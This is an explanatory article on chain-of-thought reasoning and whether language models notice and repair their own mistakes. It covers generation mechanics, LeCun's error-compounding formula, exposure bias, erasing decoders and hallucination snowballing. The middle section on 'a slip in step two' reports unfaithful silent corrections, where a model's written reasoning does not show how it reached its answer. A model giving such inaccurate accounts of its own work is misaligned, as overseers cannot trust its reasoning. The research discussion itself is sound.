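# Chain of thought as partial self-monitoring: whether language models notice and revise their own reasoning

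## How a language model writes out its reasoning, and what checking it would take

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots and the AI agents that write software run on such models. Since about 2022, researchers and companies have had the models write out intermediate reasoning, in ordinary words and formulas, before they answer. This written reasoning is called *chain of thought*, and it makes their answers to hard problems correct more often.

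It has a second possible use. A model that has written its reasoning down can also read it, and so might catch a mistake, go back and mend it, much as a student does with a sheet of rough working. How far language models really do this is in dispute, partly because "self-correction" covers several abilities that can come apart. (Words like "notice" and "doubt", applied to a model, describe what it does with text and settle nothing about whether any experience lies behind it.)

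### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes in *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes generation as a loop. The model's input is the *prefix*, which consists of the prompt and whatever the model has written so far. The model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A simple procedure then picks one, either the most likely token or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the prefix. The model runs again on the longer prefix, and the loop repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit.

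The textbook's example starts from the prefix "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If "all" is drawn, the prefix becomes "So long and thanks for all", and "the" is then the most likely next token, at 0.77. At each step, the model computes P(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎), the probability of token i given all the tokens before it.

A language model generates each token from the prompt and the text it has already written. If it writes a wrong number, that number influences later text along with the correct numbers from the question. The generation process has no step for deleting tokens, so the model can correct a mistake only by writing more text. But the mistake also remains in the model's input, so the model has a chance to notice and correct it.

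### From a few prompted steps to long traces

The phrase "chain-of-thought prompting" comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). At the time, the usual way to show a model a task was to put a few solved examples in the prompt. The Google team added the steps leading to each answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the solution explains that 2 cans of 3 make 6, and that 5 + 6 = 11. The team used the same eight handwritten examples for nearly all the sets of arithmetic problems in the study. The next question was how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only the answers. When they included the steps, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

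Without any change to the network, chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems often used in this literature. Small models gained nothing, and the chains they wrote were fluent but illogical. Wei and colleagues also tested variants to find the source of the gain. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of the working, or wrote the working after the answer, it did about as well as with no working. So the benefit seems to depend on what the steps contain and on their coming before the answer. Self-checking would also need later tokens to use the content of earlier ones.

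The study also examined 50 chains that led one model to a wrong answer. Of these, 46% were almost correct, apart from a slip in calculation, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. One would expect checking to catch such mistakes, but the examples in the prompt didn't include any checking. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compares a response of this older kind, from OpenAI's GPT-4o, with one from a newer system. In its response, GPT-4o followed a single approach to the end and never verified its answer.

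The newer system was a *reasoning model*, a model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1 came first, but OpenAI kept its reasoning hidden. The Chinese company DeepSeek then released R1, whose reasoning anyone could read. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the company trained a precursor, R1-Zero, by rewarding it only for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required place, without giving it any demonstrations of checking. Its outputs still grew longer during training and came to include verification and alternative approaches, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. In one published trace, the model is partway through an equation with nested square roots when it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation.

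Marjanović and colleagues read several hundred of R1's traces and found a consistent structure. The model restates the problem, works through to an interim answer, reconsiders it, often several times, with openings such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", and then settles on a final answer. In one example, R1 has to work out how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs 2 of blue and half that much white. R1 reaches the right answer, 3, on its first pass. It then questions its reading of "half that much" three times and returns to 3 each time.

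The cafeteria answer of 2022 has fewer than forty words and symbols. By comparison, Qian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SOMA*, found that Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, averaged 2,277 tokens per problem on GSM8K and 16,719 on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

The way R1 expresses doubt may be partly a style it learned in training, so its written doubt doesn't prove that it monitors its reasoning. Unlike R1-Zero, R1 also learned from selected traces, some of which human annotators had corrected. Marjanović and colleagues argue that a model that keeps re-examining what it has just confirmed is not faithfully tracking its own progress as people do.

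### Four parts of self-monitoring

Catching one's own mistake takes four things. *Detection* is noticing that something is wrong. *Interruption* is stopping to reconsider instead of carrying on. *Repair* is replacing the faulty step with a correct one, and *report* is saying truthfully what one has changed.

People do much the same in speech. Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, collected 959 spontaneous corrections by Dutch speakers who were describing patterns of coloured dots. A typical one, in translation, runs "Go from left again to, uh..., from pink again to blue". The speaker detects trouble, breaks off, fills the gap with an "uh" or a "sorry", and makes the repair. In irregular cases, speakers interrupted themselves and changed nothing, repaired a phrase that had nothing wrong with it, or made a mistaken repair that needed another. All of these have counterparts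 in the traces of language models.

Nelson and Narens (1990), psychologists who study memory, draw a coarser distinction in *Metamemory*. They divide thinking into an object level, which does the work, and a meta-level, which keeps a model of that work. In *monitoring*, information flows from the object level to the meta-level. In *control*, it flows the other way, and the meta-level starts, continues or stops activity at the object level. They compare the two to listening and speaking on a telephone handset. Speaking alone brings back no information, so they treat monitoring as logically independent of control. They even allow for a "spylike" system that can monitor but not control.

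Detection belongs to monitoring on this scheme, and interruption and repair belong to control. A Google DeepMind taxonomy, set out by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, makes the same split, listing "error monitoring" and "error correction" under separate headings. The split also matters in practice, since, as *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) argues, a model that gets fewer answers right but flags its errors accurately is often the more useful one. Qian and colleagues describe a real counterpart to the spy in reasoning models that state that a problem lacks necessary information and then give a definite answer anyway.

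Self-report doesn't fit neatly under either monitoring or control. Nelson and Narens treat what people say about their own thinking as data to be explained. They compare introspection to a telescope that a researcher studies to learn where it distorts. A person's account may leave out things that happened and add things that did not. The same caution applies to a model's account of its corrections, perhaps even more strongly, because a language model has no separate component built to serve as the meta-level, and the same loop generates both the reasoning and any comment on it.

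### A slip in step two

Suppose a model is asked how many pencils each classroom gets if a school buys 6 boxes of 24 pencils, hands out 58, and divides the rest equally between 2 classrooms. The correct working is 6 × 24 = 144, then 144 − 58 = 86, then 86 ÷ 2 = 43. The model gets the first step right but makes a borrowing error in the second and writes 144 − 58 = 96. That line is now in the prefix, and the text could continue in at least five ways.

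| What happens | What the model writes next | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| It misses the error | 96 ÷ 2 = 48. | 48 |
| It notices but cannot fix it | Wait, 96 + 58 is 154, not 144. So 144 − 58 = 94, and 94 ÷ 2 = 47. | 47 |
| It fixes the error openly | Wait, 96 + 58 is 154, not 144. I was ten too high: 144 − 58 = 86, and 86 ÷ 2 = 43. | 43 |
| It fixes the error silently | 86 ÷ 2 = 43. | 43 |
| It doubts a step that was right | Wait, 6 × 24 should be 134. Then 134 − 58 = 76, and 76 ÷ 2 = 38. | 38 |

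The model that answers 48 does its third step correctly, but on a number that was already wrong. The model that answers 47 detects the error and interrupts itself, and fails only at the repair. The response that openly fixes the error has all four parts.

In the silent fix, nothing in the written steps leads to the 86. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, produced cases like this on purpose. They took correct chains of thought on word problems, altered one number, had the model continue, and sorted the results by hand. They called a recovery faithful if the model's text identified the error before giving the right answer, and unfaithful if the right answer appeared without this. They found both kinds. In an unfaithful recovery, something besides the written steps must have helped produce the answer. Such recoveries may be much rarer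 when the mistake is the model's own. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a search for silent corrections in unaltered reasoning, which found them only where the model had probably seen the question in training.

The last row is a *false alarm*. The model rejects a correct 144, and the real slip disappears only by accident when it recalculates. False alarms can be harmless, as with the robe, where they only used extra tokens. They can also cast doubt on a right answer. When asked how many ways 8 people can sit round a table if 3 of them must sit together, R1 soon reached 720, which is correct, but also arrived at 240 and 480 as it kept reconsidering. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, provoked false alarms by inserting a low confidence rating after correct steps, and the share of problems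 solved fell by as much as 22.8 percentage points.

A success rate based on final answers doesn't distinguish corrections the model states from corrections it makes silently. It also combines missed errors, failed repairs and false alarms, which are failures at different steps. A rate for one step doesn't measure the others, because a model can score well on detection by flagging everything as doubtful, and well on repair by solving the problem again without having detected an error.

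A language model seems able to correct some errors without recognising them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave older models the more complex GSM8K problems and then returned their own wrong solutions to them. GPT-3.5 judged 82% of its wrong solutions to be wrong and, in a separate test, corrected 27%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% and corrected 29%. Li's explanation is that some models fix errors by accident when they solve a problem again. The 82% may overstate GPT-3.5's ability to detect errors, because Li counted only wrong solutions, and a model that judged every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

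All of these judgments rest on what a model writes, and a model might register an error without writing anything about it. Levelt faced a similar problem with speakers. People might catch their slips by listening to their own speech, inner or spoken, as they would to anyone else's, or they might have some direct access to the machinery that produces it. He leaned towards the first explanation. A language model can certainly read the text it has already written, but to find out whether it has any other way of detecting its errors, researchers have to look inside the network. The *hidden state* at a given token is the set of numbers that the network computes at that point and then uses to choose the next token. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a fact, such as "this step is wrong", from hidden states. *Steering* means adding a pattern to the hidden states, or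 removing one, to see how behaviour changes. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) applies this method to two smaller models derived from R1. Researchers can use such tools to investigate whether the model that answered 48 had registered anything wrong at 96.

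## Why token-by-token generation is called ballistic

In the pencil problem, the wrong 96 stays in the prefix whatever the model writes after it. Writing a token can therefore be compared to firing a shell, which nobody can steer or call back once it has left the gun. This sense of "ballistic" comes from research on human movement. The term is a good description of how a language model writes a single token, but a poor one of how it writes a whole chain of thought.

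### From aimed movements to the point of no return

In *The Accuracy of Voluntary Movement* (1899), the American psychologist Robert Woodworth had people draw lines of a set length in time with a metronome, with their eyes open or shut. Sight made the lines much more accurate at a slow beat but made almost no difference at a fast one, because the movement was over before people could use what they saw. Woodworth divided an aimed movement into an initial impulse, which sends the hand towards the target, and "current control", in which the person corrects the hand's path. Later researchers called the initial impulse ballistic.

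*On the Ability to Inhibit Thought and Action* (Logan and Cowan, 1984) extended the question from movement to thought. In its theory, a stop signal, or an error made during an activity, starts a stopping process that races against the activity. The activity stops if the stopping process finishes first, and otherwise runs to completion.

In *The Point of No Return in Choice Reaction Time*, Osman, Kornblum and Meyer (1986) call a process ballistic if, once started, it must run to its end and then produce a movement. Controlled processes come earlier, and a person can still cancel the movement during them. The boundary between the two is the "point of no return", a phrase the paper takes from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett.

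Osman and colleagues located this boundary with a task in which people respond to a "go" signal as fast as they can, but on some trials a "stop" signal follows after a delay L. If the controlled processes take time C and the stopping process takes time S, the person responds despite the stop signal whenever C < L + S. The longer the delay, the more often people fail to stop. Slowing only the ballistic part lengthens reaction times but doesn't change the chance of stopping, so experimenters can measure the two parts separately. The ballistic part comes immediately before the movement, so even a quick button press can be cancelled until late in its preparation.

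### What a language model cannot undo

"Ballistic" is not an established term in research on language models, and writers usually use other words. Gat, Shaul and colleagues call left-to-right generation "irrevocable" in *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*. Logan (2015) uses the same word in *The Point of No Return*, where he describes Bartlett's idea as one of "irrevocable commitment to action". *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) describes a token as "committed" to the output and beyond revision. Two other common terms are *error accumulation*, which is a possible result of this commitment, and *exposure bias*, which is a feature of training that may make the accumulation worse.

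Token-by-token generation is ballistic in the sense that, with standard decoding, a model cannot erase a token it has written. The term can also mean that nothing can change the course of an answer once the model has begun it, which is false because the model chooses every token after processing the whole prefix, including any mistake.

The mathematics is the chain rule of probability, which Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, uses to define this kind of generation. For a prompt x and an output of n tokens,

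P(w₁, …, wₙ | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is one turn of the loop. The equation holds for any probability distribution over texts, including the texts of a careful writer who often stops to correct a figure, so it places no limit on self-correction. After 144 − 58 = 96, the next factor is the probability of each token given all the text through the 96, and "Wait" can have a high probability there, depending on the network.

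To produce a single token, the network passes numbers through a fixed series of layers, and the pass always runs to its end. The ballistic stage therefore lasts for one token, after which the model can take account of what it has just written. A close parallel in research on movement is the theory of *intermittent control*, which holds that people steer their bodies by a series of short ballistic actions inside a larger feedback loop. *Does the Motor System Need Intermittent Control?* (Loram and colleagues, 2014) argues for this theory.

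A chain of thought could still be ballistic in practice if the model settled its whole course, or its answer, before writing the first word. There is some evidence of this kind of planning, since earlier studies found that hidden states contain information about later reasoning before the model has written any of it. In *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used probes to measure how far ahead this information reaches across a range of tasks, and found that it reaches only a short way. Most long chains are therefore poorly described as ballistic, although on an easy question the answer may be close enough for the model to plan it from the start.

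### LeCun's argument that errors must accumulate

The best-known argument from irrevocable tokens to unreliable answers comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was for many years Meta's chief AI scientist. The technical name for the loop is *autoregressive* generation, because, as Raschka explains in *Autoregressive text generation*, the model's own output becomes part of its input. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) calls autoregressive language models "doomed". He supposes that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

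P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001, or an average of one error per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer is correct about 37% of the time. Halving e only doubles the length at which the probability of a correct answer falls to any given level. A Japanese page of notes, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces posts in which LeCun granted that training can reduce e. But he held that training cannot remove the problem, and that a solution would require giving up autoregressive generation.

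Long chains of thought are hard to reconcile with the formula. Qwen3-8B, the small reasoning model in the first section, averaged 16,719 tokens on problems from the AIME competition. At e = 0.001, its chance of writing that much without an error would be about one in 18 million. For an even chance, e would have to be about one in 24,000. Reasoning models do solve such problems, so either their error rate per token is very low or they can make mistakes and still reach the right answer. A success rate alone doesn't show which.

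Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists its assumptions, which are that e is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that no error is recoverable. By September 2025, LeCun's own slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to the trade outlet PPC Land.

The formula doesn't require errors to be independent if e is the chance of going wrong at a token when every earlier token was right. It does require e to be constant, which is harder to defend, since many tokens in a solution are connecting words and the reasoning can fail at only a few. If only 100 of the 1,000 tokens carried the risk of 0.001, the chance of a correct answer would be about 90%.

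LeCun's argument depends mainly on the assumption that the model never recovers from a mistake. He pictures a tree of all possible token sequences, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Suppose a model writes 96, then "Wait", and then corrects itself to 43. If that response counts as incorrect, the model can't return to the smaller tree after a mistake, but the formula then gives the chance of flawless working, which is not what most users care about. If the response counts as correct, the 96 never took the model outside the smaller tree, because a correct continuation still existed. Then e must be the chance of a mistake the model won't recover from, which can't be determined just from how often it makes mistakes.

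The formula may also underestimate errors. In ordinary training, the model predicts each token of an existing text from the true tokens before it, a method called *teacher forcing*. The online essay *LLMs are trained to assume their output is perfect* attributes this to efficiency. The model can learn from all 1,024 predictions in a 1,024-character example in one step, whereas writing the text itself would take 1,024 steps and teach it less. But a model learning to add 1 + 2 + 3 in stages then always sees a correct first stage before it predicts the next, so it gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes. This mismatch between training and generation is called *exposure bias*. After a mistake, the prefix is unlike the text the model learned from, so further mistakes may become more likely, which would raise e.

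Exposure bias comes from how a model is trained, while irrevocable tokens come from how it generates text. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* that critics often conflate the two phases. The difference matters because developers can change the training and keep the decoder. Human text contains some mistakes followed by corrections, so any model has a little material for learning to correct errors. With reinforcement learning, R1-Zero also learned from chains of thought it had written itself, including their mistakes, so the text it saw in training was much closer to what it sees in use.

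### Adding a chance of recovery

LeCun's calculation changes a great deal if the model can get back on track. Suppose that a chain on track goes wrong at each token with probability e, as before, and that a chain off track returns with probability r. Miranda proposes a two-state process of this kind as the rival to LeCun's formula. If pₜ is the probability of being on track after t tokens, then

pₜ₊₁ = (1 − e)pₜ + r(1 − pₜ)

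The probability settles where the losses, ep, equal the gains, r(1 − p), which gives a long-run share of time on track of

p = r / (e + r)

With e = 0.001 and r = 0.05, this is 0.05/0.051, or about 98%. On average, a chain that goes wrong stays wrong for 20 tokens, roughly the length of a sentence, then stays right for 1,000 tokens before the next mistake. When r is above zero, the probability no longer approaches zero as the chain gets longer.

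| Chance of recovery per token (r) | On track after 1,000 tokens | On track after 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (LeCun's formula) | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 39% | 9% |
| 0.001 | 57% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 91% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 98% |

These figures give the chance that the chain is on track at a given moment, such as when the model states its answer, not the chance that it never went wrong. False alarms that spoil a correct step count as errors, so a model that doubts itself too readily has a higher e. The figures also assume that every error is equally easy to recover from, regardless of its cause or how long ago the model made it.

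That last assumption is the weakest, because the gap in knowledge that produces an error can also keep the model from noticing it. Suppose the model never catches one error in a hundred. With e = 0.001, it then makes a permanent error once in every 100,000 tokens on track. If it recovers quickly from the rest, its chance of avoiding a permanent error is about 99% over 1,000 tokens, 85% over 16,719, and LeCun's 37% over 100,000. His formula is therefore right for errors a model cannot recover from, and the dispute is then about how common those errors are. Experiments that plant errors in chains of thought have found that recovery varies widely between models and kinds of error.

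Miranda suggests fitting both formulas to success rates at different output lengths, but has not reported a result. His test would also give the model a *verifier*, a program that accepts or rejects each step, such as the checker of the proof language Lean. Majumdar proves that an ideal verifier that inspects and repairs the text from time to time can keep errors from building up. His other results show, in effect, that an early error does more harm when more of the later text depends on it. The accumulated error stays below a limit when each token depends mainly on its neighbours, as he takes to be typical of code, but it cannot fall below a certain level when dependence reaches across the whole text.

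An external verifier can supply the recovery chance r. In intrinsic self-correction, the model has no tool or checker, so r has to come from the model's own reading of its text.

### The written text as memory

LeCun also objects that an autoregressive model performs a constant number of computational steps between input and output. This is correct for one token, because the network uses the same fixed number of layers for hard and easy questions. But when a model writes a chain of thought, it runs the whole network again for every token, and each run can build on the results of earlier ones.

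In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied how writing intermediate tokens changes what a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can compute. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer that must answer at once cannot solve some simple problems that require many sequential steps, such as tracking the state of a basic machine through a long list of inputs. It can solve them if it first writes a number of tokens proportional to the length of the input. With a polynomial number of tokens, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. These theorems establish what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, but they don't guarantee that training will find that setting.

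The text gives the model a feedback loop. Within one pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Each layer can use hidden states from earlier tokens, but only what the layers below it computed, so the results at the top get back to the bottom only as a written token. The essay *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* argues that the model has no hidden state of mind that lasts from one token to the next, and that anything like a concept or a strategy exists only during the computation of a single token. The network does keep hidden states from earlier tokens to save time, but it could recompute all of them from the text, so the text is the only memory it needs.

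In their commentary on *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that activity in the brain keeps circulating through loops, while a transformer makes only a one-way pass and processes information "in a reactive mode". They consider this a key difference but mention two things that reduce it. The layers carry out steps in sequence, as in mental arithmetic, and a model that keeps producing output has "a dynamic loop" that connects its present internal state with what it has written and what it will write.

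The check in the pencil problem, 96 + 58 = 154, depends on this loop through the text because the 96 must still be there to add to.

### Speakers cannot unsay words either

Human speakers are in much the same position. They cannot take back a spoken word and can only add a correction, such as "uh, I mean pink". Levelt built his theory of self-repair around this fact. In his account, one component of the mind forms a message, another turns it into words and sounds, and a third articulates them. Speakers have little or no access to how these components work, but they can attend to the product, either as overt speech or as "inner speech", the phrase prepared for articulation. The system that understands other people's speech also processes this product, and a monitor compares the result with what the speaker meant to say.

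Levelt gives two main reasons for preferring this theory to one in which the monitor has direct access to the production process. People can already detect mistakes in other people's speech, so it is simpler to suppose that they use the same ability on their own. Speech production also seems too fast and automatic for anyone to inspect its intermediate stages. In his recordings, speakers stopped promptly after detecting trouble, but they sometimes detected it late. In "Go from left again to, uh", the speaker said three more syllables after the wrong word before stopping.

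On this account, a system can correct itself effectively even if it can't take back its output. Gauvin and Hartsuiker (2020), in *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring*, report that speakers revise about one utterance in ten, and that they correct 70–80% of their sound errors and 50–63% of their word-choice errors.

The same review gives reasons to doubt that listening to oneself fully explains how speakers catch their errors. Hearing an error, recognising it and stopping takes an estimated 350 to 400 milliseconds, but many interruptions come about 140 milliseconds after the error begins. A speaker who says "v- horizontal" must have caught the wrong word before hearing it. Levelt's theory can explain this through inner speech, but other findings fit the theory less well. Some patients with brain damage understand speech normally but don't notice their own errors. One woman who had lost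 almost all ability to understand speech corrected many of her own sound errors but ignored her errors of meaning. Gauvin and Hartsuiker conclude that people can monitor their own speech separately from understanding speech, and they propose a model based on conflict between competing responses.

In standard decoding, a language model can't catch a word before saying it, as a person can, because each token enters the prefix as soon as the decoding procedure picks it. The closest thing a reasoning model has to inner speech is its chain of thought as a whole. A mistake there stays in the prefix, but the model can still keep it out of the final answer.

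### Decoders that can erase

Only ever adding tokens is a design choice, and researchers have tried several ways of relaxing it. The most direct is to let the model delete tokens. In *SequenceMatch* (2023), Chris Cundy and Stefano Ermon added a backspace token that removes the token before it, and trained the model to use it when its text drifts away from the kind it learned from. Gat and colleagues instead changed the sampling, so that the model repeatedly revisits a window of recent tokens and may replace any of them in light of what came later. After they trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model to do this on a further 100 billion tokens, its scores on reasoning and coding tests rose by about 10% in relative terms. *Reflection-window decoding* is more selective and rewrites a recent stretch of text only when the model's uncertainty suggests that something has gone wrong.

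Other methods work on whole steps of reasoning. *Toward Adaptive Reasoning in Large Language Models with Thought Rollback* (2024) attributes the spread of errors to "forward-only reasoning". In its framework, the model examines its steps, and when it finds a bad one, it returns to an earlier point and reasons again from there. It keeps an account of what went wrong to inform the new attempt.

Text diffusion models drop the left-to-right order. A common type starts from a row of blanks and fills in many positions at once over several rounds, using the whole draft each time. In the basic version, the model can't change a position once it has filled it, but versions with *token editing* let it overwrite tokens it has already placed.

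All these methods make interruption and repair easier, but they all depend on detecting errors. A decoder that can delete tokens still needs some signal that a token is wrong, and if the signal is poor, it will delete correct tokens too. Erasing also hides the correction. When an ordinary model writes "Wait, 96 + 58 is 154", anyone who reads the chain can see the mistake and the correction. If a decoder replaces the 96 with 86, the remaining text contains no sign of the error, either for a reader or for the model when it generates the next token.

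## Whether models build on their own early mistakes

After a wrong step such as 144 − 58 = 96, a language model can carry on from the error or write "Wait" and reconsider. The first well-known experiments seemed to show that models carry on, because the models stated an answer at once and then made up reasons for it. Later work suggests that much of this happened because the models wrote the answer before the reasoning.

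### Answering first and explaining afterwards

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions that are hard to answer without working through steps. Questions in the first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and it always was. Those in the second asked whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. Each question in the third set listed 12 flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible.

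Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT yes-or-no questions. GPT-4 began its reply with Yes or No 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT 98.40%. On average, GPT-4 got 83% of the questions wrong and ChatGPT 60%, and they justified every wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677, which is prime, was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). The team then asked the same model about the justification alone in a new conversation, for instance whether 13 divides the number. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false justifications, and ChatGPT 67%. The team calls this *hallucination snowballing*. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and here the first one led to others that the model would apparently not have made otherwise.

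The recognition rates may overstate how often the models recognised their mistakes. For the primes and the flights, the correct answer to the second question was always No, so a model that leaned towards No would have scored well without recognising anything. GPT-4 did lean that way on the primes, wrongly answering No to 374 of the 500 original questions. ChatGPT rejected only 37% of its false factorisations. Even so, the models contradicted themselves, asserting a claim in one conversation and denying it in another.

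When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, GPT-4's error rate fell from 83.4% to 3.9%, a drop of about 95%, and ChatGPT's fell from 60.1% to 9.4%, a drop of about 84%. Most of the models' commitment to early mistakes in this experiment therefore came from a habit of answering before reasoning. They could have picked this up from people, who also tend to say yes or no first. But the researchers chose questions on which the habit would do harm, so it probably accounts for a much smaller share of such commitment on everyday questions.

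GPT-4 still gave 58 wrong answers with the new prompt, and 55 of them included a false claim that it rejected when asked separately. This count doesn't show how often a mistake in a chain of thought snowballs, because it covers only chains that ended in a wrong answer and leaves out any in which GPT-4 made a mistake and then recovered.

A bad first token seems to be a minor cause of error on ordinary factual questions. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) looked for wrong answers that a model gave even though it had assigned the right one a probability of at least 0.2. In some of these, the first token was already wrong, as when a model wrote "Mos", the start of "Moscow", although the answer was Saint Petersburg. Such cases made up 6.0% of the wrong answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 10.2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The shares were lower in small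 models of the same families.

Text diffusion models, which don't have to write from left to right, can also settle on a final answer while the reasoning above it is still changing. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) found that three such models were more accurate when made to fill in the answer later, although the test's layout had a separate slot for the answer, which itself encouraged early answers.

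### Past mistakes as a pattern to continue

Asking for the reasoning first doesn't help with mistakes already in the prefix. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied these mistakes with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. When they answered without reasoning, nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

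The error rate rose as the task went on, although a small constant error rate could also produce a decline like this, as in LeCun's formula. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added properly to whatever total it had given before, so the rise was not just old errors carrying forward. The cause could have been the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, they rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

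Both causes mattered. With a flawless history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. But the accuracy of these large models also fell steadily as the share of wrong totals in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*, and they found that making models larger didn't eliminate it. They tentatively suggest that because a model is trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, it follows a history full of wrong totals with another wrong total. The same ability to continue a pattern lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt.

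Conversations show a similar effect. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong answers into the earlier turns of a conversation and then asked the question again. Performance fell by a further 14% or more as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Wrong options picked at random from a multiple-choice list also lowered performance, so the mistakes didn't have to be plausible.

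In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) set a model's first answer to Yes or No and measured how this changed its answer to a different question about the same thing. For example, the first question might be whether chess is a sport, and the second whether it is physically demanding. The two versions of each conversation differed by one token. The first answer affected the second in all 22 models, which ran without reasoning, and removing a single pattern from the hidden states eliminated at least 83% of the effect in each model.

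Strengthening the pattern for Yes sometimes made a Yes to the second question less likely, so the effect was more than repetition. This happened for more questions in models with *instruction tuning*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Some influence from earlier answers is desirable, since a model that has called chess a sport should answer related questions consistently. The prefix does harm when the first answer is wrong and there is no other reason to stay consistent with it.

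### Bad starts that wear off

Language models can recover from a bad start, which should get worse if they only extended what they had already written. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) gave two small models 64 numbers drawn at random around some average and asked for more numbers like them. When the true average was 10, the first number from Llama-3.1-8B averaged about −2. Its later numbers moved back towards the true average, sometimes overshot it, and then settled close to it. Qwen-2.5-7B showed the same pattern with a smaller initial bias.

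Yan and colleagues explain this in Bayesian terms. A prompt from outside differs slightly from the text the model produces, so at first the model relies more on its general expectations. As its own output accumulates, it becomes more certain what the prompt calls for. To test this, they replaced the 64 original numbers with 64 that the model had generated. Llama's first number then averaged 9.4 instead of −2 when the true average was 10. But across the seven true averages they tried, Llama started closer to the truth for five, one of them only barely, and further away for two.

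The model's recovery doesn't clearly show that it detected that its first few numbers were off. The 64 original numbers remained in the prefix throughout the first test, so the model could return to the right range just by following them. A wrong intermediate result in a proof or calculation has no such correct examples around it. Yan and colleagues also caution that ordinary prose may behave differently from lists of numbers.

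Their other experiment suggests that a model's course becomes more fixed as it writes. The models produced lists of 60 guesses at people's heights, and the researchers tried to predict each guess from the hidden states eight tokens earlier. The predictions were poor early in the lists, but by the end they accounted for almost 80% of the variation in Llama's guesses and nearly all of it in Qwen's. However, the later guesses may have been easier to predict simply because the models always chose the most likely token, which can make lists repetitive.

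### Choosing the end of a line before its beginning

Rhyme is a good test of whether a model looks ahead, because the last word of a line has to fit both the rhyme and everything before it. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers had the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break before this line, its hidden states already contained patterns for candidate endings, including "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words in the middle also changed, so the model had been choosing them to suit the ending.

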